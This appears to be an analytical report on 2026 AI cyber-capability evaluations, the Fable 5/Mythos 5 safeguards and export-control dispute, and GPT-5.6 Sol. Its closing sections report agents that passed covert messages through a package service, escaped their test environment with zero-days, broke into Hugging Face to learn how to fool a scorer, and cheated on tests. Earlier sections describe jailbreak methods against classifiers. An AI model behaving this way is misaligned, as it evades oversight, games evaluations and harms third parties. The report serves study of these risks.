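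This network has no defenders, lacks the security tools that real companies often have, and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. It judged GPT-5.5 in almost the same terms. OpenAI's thresholds concern "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" targets, so finishing The Last Ones does not by itself put a model in either tier.

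The results could also understate both models' abilities, because their scores were still rising when they ran out of tokens. At first, neither model could solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI's figures for the two models changed several times over the following weeks:

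| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert tasks, first figure** | 73% | 66.7% |
| **Expert tasks, side by side** | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| **The Last Ones, first figure** | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones, AISI's report on GPT-5.5** | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones, AISI's follow-up** | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower, AISI's follow-up** | 3 of 10 (newer version) | None |

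### Reconciling 73% with 68.6%

Mythos Preview was ahead by about six points in the first figures for expert tasks, but GPT-5.5 was ahead by about three in the side-by-side comparison. It is unclear from these results which model is better.

The percentages are less precise than they look. They are all consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 expert tasks. On that basis, GPT-5.5's 71.4% is 75 successes and Mythos Preview's 68.6% is 72. Mythos Preview's earlier 73% would be 77 successes, five more than in the later comparison. Rerunning the test or using a slightly different version of the model could produce a difference of that size. A change in the tasks or the grading is a less likely cause, because GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% both times.

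AISI reported GPT-5.5's first score as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points. The margin would be only about 9 points if all 105 attempts were independent, but a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so five tries at one task give much less information than one try at each of five tasks. All four scores are well within this margin of one another, so they are best read as noisy measurements of about the same level of ability.

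### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The same calculation for GPT-5.5's two successes gives an interval of about 3% to 56%.

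These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the results don't show which model is better. If both models had a 25% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about four times in five. AISI would need roughly 300 attempts per model to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability. GPT-5.5's total went from one to two to three in successive reports, a bigger change than the gap commentators were discussing between the two models.

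AISI's April results don't show that the models are equally capable either, although the scores were similar. The intervals are wide enough to allow for Mythos Preview succeeding half the time and GPT-5.5 succeeding one time in ten.

### A stronger Mythos and a faster trend

The near-tie also involved a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic was restricting. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer checkpoint, a version from later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had solved both. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies this stronger version as the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April.

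Even this lead could be partly due to chance. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get at least six of the nine successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time, and all three on Cooling Tower about 11% of the time. Because both results favor Mythos Preview, they are more convincing together than either is alone, and they suggest that the restricted model was better at long attacks.

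AISI also revised its estimate of how fast the whole field is advancing. It estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered that figure to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster one.

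The estimate is poorly supported for the longest tasks. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Yet both models failed about three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks with 20 times as many tokens, so the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model.

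### Finding flaws and building exploits

Much of the argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated came from treating finding security flaws and exploiting them as one skill. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier cited AISI's results under the title *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* and pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5. But AISI's tasks require a model both to find a flaw and to exploit it, so a similar score does not show which of the two a model is good at.

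In June, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, though its estimates had wide margins of error. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (range 1 to 5). Epoch AI offered two explanations for why others had missed the gap. Some had tested the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap showed on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and gives a model credit for each level of control it gains.

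Anthropic's experiment with the Firefox browser gives a rough idea of how much Mythos Preview improved on the company's earlier models. Anthropic gave each model a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked it 250 times to turn one into an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, but when Anthropic removed those, it still did better than its predecessors with other bugs. However, the experiment left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over a web page. A success therefore fell short of a real attack on Firefox, and it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's failure to build a complete exploit against software in its standard configuration.

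Finding flaws is a different story. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like the work of Mythos Preview, and some of it surely was. But Anthropic had also offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. (Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.)

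The best test may be curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had found anything more advanced than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and thought the new model was better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements still matter because a person has to check every report.

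XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking tests, came to a similarly mixed view after trying Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the company praised the model's precision, especially its ability to read source code. XBOW's chart gives Mythos Preview odds of about 11 to 1 of finding a flaw, against about 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. The gap is smaller when expressed as success rates, which are about 92% and 88%. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

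The two models performed similarly on complete attacks. Mythos Preview averaged a 29% success rate on Irregular's CyScenarioBench and GPT-5.5 averaged 26%, and Irregular told Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable. So the models were probably similar at finding flaws and at running whole attacks in test networks, with Mythos Preview clearly ahead at turning a flaw in well-defended software into a working exploit. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 lacking in that last skill when it decided against a Critical rating.

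### The fix that AISI could not check

OpenAI's case for a public release depended on its safeguards, which AISI also tested. After six hours of work, AISI's experts had a universal jailbreak that got harmful help from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions with the model working as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to retest had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

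OpenAI replied in the system card that it remained committed to working with AISI. It also cited separate campaigns by outside experts to break the safeguards, and reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those campaigns had confirmed. This shows that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses those experts found. It is much weaker evidence that a new team would fail to find another, which is the more important question given that AISI had needed only six hours. In February, AISI had taken about ten hours to break the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. The two attacks may have differed in many ways, but these figures give no sign that OpenAI's safeguards were becoming harder to break.

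In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection. But he objected to "a private company grading its own homework", and applied the same criticism to Anthropic, which could have released Mythos Preview in the same way if it had wanted to.

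### Whether safeguards can justify the difference

The danger a model poses to the public depends on what it can do, who can use it, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. In principle, GPT-5.5 with reliable safeguards could be less dangerous in the hands of millions than Mythos Preview, with no blocking, in the hands of 40 organisations. One careless partner would be enough to let an attacker use Mythos Preview at full strength. Restricting access is not foolproof, and Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos that same week as a reason to doubt Anthropic's security.

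The two approaches need different amounts of proof. To justify its release, Anthropic had to believe that it had chosen its partners well and could monitor them. OpenAI had to believe that its safeguards would withstand skilled attackers among the general public, although they had failed the one government test of this.

However, keeping a model from most people also hampers cyber defence. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States felt at a disadvantage without Mythos Preview, and that even CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, reportedly had no access. OpenAI's Trusted Access was open to a much wider range of defenders. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" to justify keeping control of AI to itself. Altman had a competing model to sell, and Epoch AI's findings on exploits are good evidence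 against the charge. The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is not a good reason to dismiss the danger, because that model was weaker at building exploits and its safeguards, though imperfect, were switched on.

Restricting Mythos Preview probably still gave defenders some extra time to patch after GPT-5.5 came out, though less than Anthropic had hoped for. Axios reported that Anthropic had expected it to take six to 18 months for another company to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Judging by AISI's April tests, OpenAI did so in 16 days. If those tests covered every relevant ability, the restriction would have served little purpose after that, because anyone who got past OpenAI's safeguards would have had nearly everything Anthropic was holding back. But on Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits equaled about four or five months of ordinary progress.

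If its safeguards had passed an independent test, OpenAI would have had a good argument for releasing a High model to the public while Anthropic held back a somewhat stronger one. But in April the safeguards had a known failure, and AISI had not been able to check the repair. It would have been worth correcting the configuration and letting AISI try again before the launch to find out whether the repair worked.

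## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two releases, and government intervention

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters meant to block access to its hacking capabilities. Vetted partners, starting with the members of Project Glasswing, got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

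### One model in two configurations

Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of a single model with the same weights (the parameters a model learns in training). Fable 5 differs in having classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When they detect one in Anthropic's apps, the earlier and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice about the switch. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they opt in to the same fallback.

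Anthropic's tests without the filters show what a user loses in the switch to Opus 4.8:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefox: attempts that gave a working exploit** | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| **ExploitBench: share of capability flags captured** | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| **OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model crashed the program or did better** | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
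| **OSS-Fuzz: targets where it could at least write to memory** | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| **CyberGym: known flaws reproduced** | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

In OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, a model gets patched open-source software and no hints, and has to find a flaw and start exploiting it. In CyberGym, the model only has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Opus 4.8 does almost as well as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but is only a tenth as successful at building Firefox exploits. The fallback therefore mainly removes the ability to build exploits, which set Mythos Preview apart from GPT-5.5 in April, and leaves users with much of the ability to find flaws.

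### How the filter works

Anthropic screens cyber requests in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block it. To train this system, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited exchanges, added variations that imitate jailbreaks, and then used automated attackers to generate more. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expected those to enable the most abuse.

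When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the filter on, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns in a test that allows 300. Until an attempt is flagged, the user is working with the full model, and Anthropic published no score for what Fable 5 achieves in those turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives no extra help. That is plausible for people who ask openly, but it may not hold for attackers, who would try to disguise their requests.

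### Attempts to break it

Anthropic wanted the filter to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect it to be unbreakable and planned to repair any weaknesses they found. It gave testers tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or compromising a system, so that if Fable 5 failed, the reason would be the filter and not a lack of skill.

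Anthropic's automated attacker provides the clearest comparison with earlier models. It could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal safeguards, but it got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The attacker was built on Opus 4.7, so a stronger attacker might do better.

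A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks for individual tasks but no universal one. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with a similar filter, not Fable 5. They had no API access for automated attacks and could not rewind after a block, whereas Anthropic's own attacker could rewind. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

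Skilled outside teams got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used one strategy to get Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw, though adapting the strategy to the launch version took five days. AISI tested the final safeguards, and within a few hours its experts had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task using tools, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against comparing these times with its tests of other models, so the times do not show whether Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

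These results are good evidence that Fable 5 resisted misuse much better than earlier Claude models, but weaker evidence that it would hold off an expert team for long. Anthropic could fairly claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. But AISI's method already worked on several kinds of question, and within three days AISI came close to the limit of what Anthropic hoped the filter would withstand.

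### The cost to legitimate users

The filter also blocks dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence. For such work Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8, with access through its Cyber Verification Program. Judging by the CyberGym scores, a maintainer who wants to reproduce a known bug loses little by using Opus 4.8 instead. Someone looking for new flaws loses more, and a security tester who needs a working exploit loses nearly all of the new model's advantage.

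Anthropic acknowledged that it had favoured coverage over precision to launch sooner. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company put the share of sessions that trigger a fallback at under 5%, counting biology and chemistry as well as cyber. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on defenders, since most sessions have nothing to do with security. Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 refuses only 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API is also a poor measure, because the test covers 16 policy areas and presumably does not count a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it. The share of legitimate security requests that the filter blocks would be more useful, but Anthropic did not include it in the card's cyber results.

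All Fable 5 customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic admitted that the requirement had a real cost for its business.

### What the tier classifies

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but still needs people to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out operations "completely and autonomously", develop new offensive capabilities and persist by adapting. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1.

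AISI tested early versions, and its results are compatible with that rating. Mythos 5 took over the simulated company network in The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview, but could not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range. No model has finished "Doing Life", a new range that adds basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other.

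However, none of these ranges has active defenders, so they can't show whether the model would adapt and persist. In OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 took control of a program's execution on 13 of about 830 targets, starting without a hint about the flaw. It is unclear whether that counts as novel offensive capability, and Anthropic did not explain which result would have moved the model into Tier 2.

Tier 1 is too broad to give much guidance on release. It covers both a model that meaningfully helps a human attacker and one that can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Anthropic wrote that it had "chosen" to add the blocking safeguards although Mythos 5 was in Tier 1, which suggests that the framework did not require them. The company had also been more careful than its written policy required with Mythos Preview in April.

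Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the tier also cannot be the reason that anyone may use Fable 5 but only vetted partners may use Mythos 5. Anthropic based that decision on the release configuration, which is the model together with its filters and permitted users. Fortune (2026) quoted Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, as saying that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

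Classifying configurations makes sense because the public uses a product, not the bare weights, but it makes the classification much less stable. A model's abilities stay roughly the same after release, apart from better elicitation, while a single new jailbreak can give whoever finds it something close to Mythos 5. A repaired filter can remove that access the next day. The distinction also disappears if someone steals the weights, and Anthropic conceded in its discussion of biological risk that a determined, well-resourced state might do so. Security controls therefore have to match the unfiltered model, even if the rules for release depend on the filter.

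### The executive order

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an order that gave the federal government a part in such decisions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, told several agencies to set up two things within 60 days:

- **A classified benchmark.** It measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the level at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
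- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

The government would thus see a model before even defenders like those in Project Glasswing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points to earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the standards agency NIST their major new models before and after release. The secret threshold and the NSA's power to apply it went further than those agreements.

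The order describes the benchmark as measuring what a model can do, and that description doesn't mention safeguards. If the benchmark works that way, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be one covered model despite their different releases.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that imposing such a system would legally have required a new law or an existing power that the order did not invoke. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power.

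### The withdrawal on 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

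The government published no test result or capability threshold to justify this. Anthropic wrote that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the jailbreak had apparently come from Amazon.

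Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release new ones, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

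The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a strong reply if Anthropic described the evidence accurately, because removing Fable 5 doesn't protect anyone from flaws that other models can find. But a demonstration on easy flaws does not show that the technique would fail on harder ones, and the model behind Fable 5's filter was far better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Officials may also have known more than they told the company. The technique is difficult for any filter to handle because defenders also need to fix flaws in a codebase.

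The directive was also poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak. It restricted users by nationality, so its terms would have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using Fable 5 but not American criminals. The directive covered Mythos 5 too, whose vetted users had no cyber filter to bypass. These terms make more sense if the government was concerned about the underlying model or who could access it, but this is a guess because no reasons were published. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists as grounds both the disagreement over the jailbreak and a broader concern about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

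Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and argued that it stretched export law beyond its purpose. It added that the government's existing dispute with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a supply chain risk.

### The return of both models

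The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

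Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. According to the Free Press Journal, the company said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That result covers only one technique, and others may still work. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's experts thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had apparently led it to act. However, the public learned of CAISI's opinion from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in repeating it.

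The episode showed that there was no shared measure of how severe a jailbreak is. In its *Newsroom*, Anthropic announced a proposal, made with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, for an industry-wide way to score severity. Such a score would have been useful on 12 June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a jailbreak that found minor, known flaws was serious enough to justify a recall.

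### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its next model without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that GPT-5.6, which the company rated below Critical, would go first to a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited release "at their request". It also told the government which partners were taking part.

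OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on the framework.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the executive order gives a criterion that would explain the request. OpenAI justified a phased release on safety grounds, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch until the government asked it to change course. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

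### Voluntary framework or licensing system

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. In his view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The government now decides which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress.

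*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it, and thought events in June had proved this correct.

The case for calling this licensing is strong for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since Commerce required a licence to export them. For GPT-5.6, it depends on what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused. Fear of similar treatment is a reasonable explanation given the timing, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government and could have agreed to a short delay without being forced. Conner acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects to secret, unchecked power,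 which a president could use to favour a friendly company or deny a political opponent early access. He wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, then sued to enforce a request for information about the framework. Allen (2026) announced the lawsuit on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

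Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could end outside testing by bodies like Britain's AISI, which supplied the most troubling evidence about Fable 5's filter before its release.

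The one real advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train their models to do well on it. The government could keep that advantage and still publish the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tiers show. Unless it publishes at least that much, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treats similar models alike, or whether good safeguards count in a developer's favour.

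### Later Claude models

Anthropic kept the two-release arrangement after the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, with adjusted safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Both again used the same underlying model, according to TechSpot. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions but still has some. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current public version as available to individual subscribers, businesses and developers.

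With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tried to limit the model's cyber capability as well as access to it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training. Opus 5 still hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. A model that is weaker at attacks can have a looser filter, which redirects fewer legitimate requests. However, a model that is good at programming will still pick up some cyber skills, and defenders who need the strongest cyber model must still apply for Mythos.

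## GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face break-in: critics say the tier was too low

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model it had released, High but not Critical. That week, copies of Sol and of a stronger unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several critics said the break-in met OpenAI's own description of Critical. Their case is good for the unreleased model, which carried out most of the break-in and has no published tier, but weak for Sol.

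### Why OpenAI rated Sol below Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, in the High tier. Earlier models had solved nearly all of OpenAI's old capture-the-flag tasks, so the company chose 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved. Sol scored 96.7% on them, well above the threshold for High.

Only one test, VulnLMP, had a threshold for Critical. In it, Sol spent several days looking for flaws in well-defended software such as browsers, as GPT-5.5 had done in April. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, in one case through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. But it never built a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI again blamed the model's poor judgment about which leads to pursue, and counted the result as evidence against a Critical rating.

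Outside testers found Sol somewhat stronger than GPT-5.5:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI, expert tasks** | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| **AISI, The Last Ones completed** | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **AISI, Doing Life: reached step 21 of 23** | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **Irregular, CyScenarioBench average** | About 25% | 28% |
| **Irregular, FrontierCyber challenges solved** | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

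AISI drew the same limited conclusion as in April: Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

FrontierCyber is the most relevant of these tests to the Critical threshold because the model has to find and exploit zero-days in current commercial products. Sol's finds included serious flaws in a widely used database system and a common mobile operating system. These results come close to OpenAI's first criterion for Critical. However, Sol failed nine in ten challenges, including all of the hardest, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws. Irregular judged that Sol was still limited against hardened targets and poor at the practical side of running an attack.

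On this evidence, a rating below Critical was reasonable. But OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP to rule out Critical, and a failure there shows only what the model achieved with one set-up.

OpenAI also warned in the system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. AISI caught Sol trying to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. METR saw so much cheating that it did not trust its own measurement of how long a task Sol could complete. None of this affected the cyber tier, which depends on what a model can do.

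### How the models got out

OpenAI was testing Sol and the unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but its service for installing software packages could reach the internet.

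According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began in May, when agents (running copies of a model equipped with tools) started using the package service to leave messages for one another during training. In late June, other agents took administrator control of the service. After it crashed, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents used a zero-day to get through the service by another route and reach the internet again.

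Some agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and were running commands on its servers by 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

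Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July.

OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The two groups counted 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

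The two groups also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive, which was that the models were after the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that knowing this about the scorer could not have helped them, because the scorer in use did not check how an agent had obtained its string. The system card describes a version of ExploitGym with a judge that does check, so OpenAI had apparently run the benchmark in more than one form.

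The unreleased model, which is about the same size as Sol, developed the main attack chain. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. One Sol agent repeated an exploit that had already worked and ran code on another server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents copied or read small amounts of private data.

### Whether the attack met the Critical threshold

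On 25 July, Nolan (2026) quoted three critics in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the criteria, because the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

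They were speaking a month before OpenAI published its technical report. With the facts from that report, the comparison looks like this:

| Part of the threshold | For a Critical rating | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Working zero-day exploits** | Agents built several, for the package service and for Hugging Face's software | Nothing |
| **"All severity levels"** | Some of the exploits gave agents control of servers | No known zero-day in the core of an operating system |
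| **"Many" hardened, critical systems** | Agents got through the defences of two companies | The zero-days were mostly in two companies' software, and exposed credentials helped |
| **No human intervention** | Nobody directed the attack | Staff set up the tests and restarted them after the outage |
| **Novel strategy, carried out from start to finish** | Agents planned and completed the whole attack | Many individual steps were familiar ones |
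| **Only a goal to work from** | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | The original task was a detailed technical exercise |

Johnston himself suggested that "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. Agents gained that kind of control over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but they did it by adapting a published exploit for a known flaw, so it doesn't count as a zero-day.

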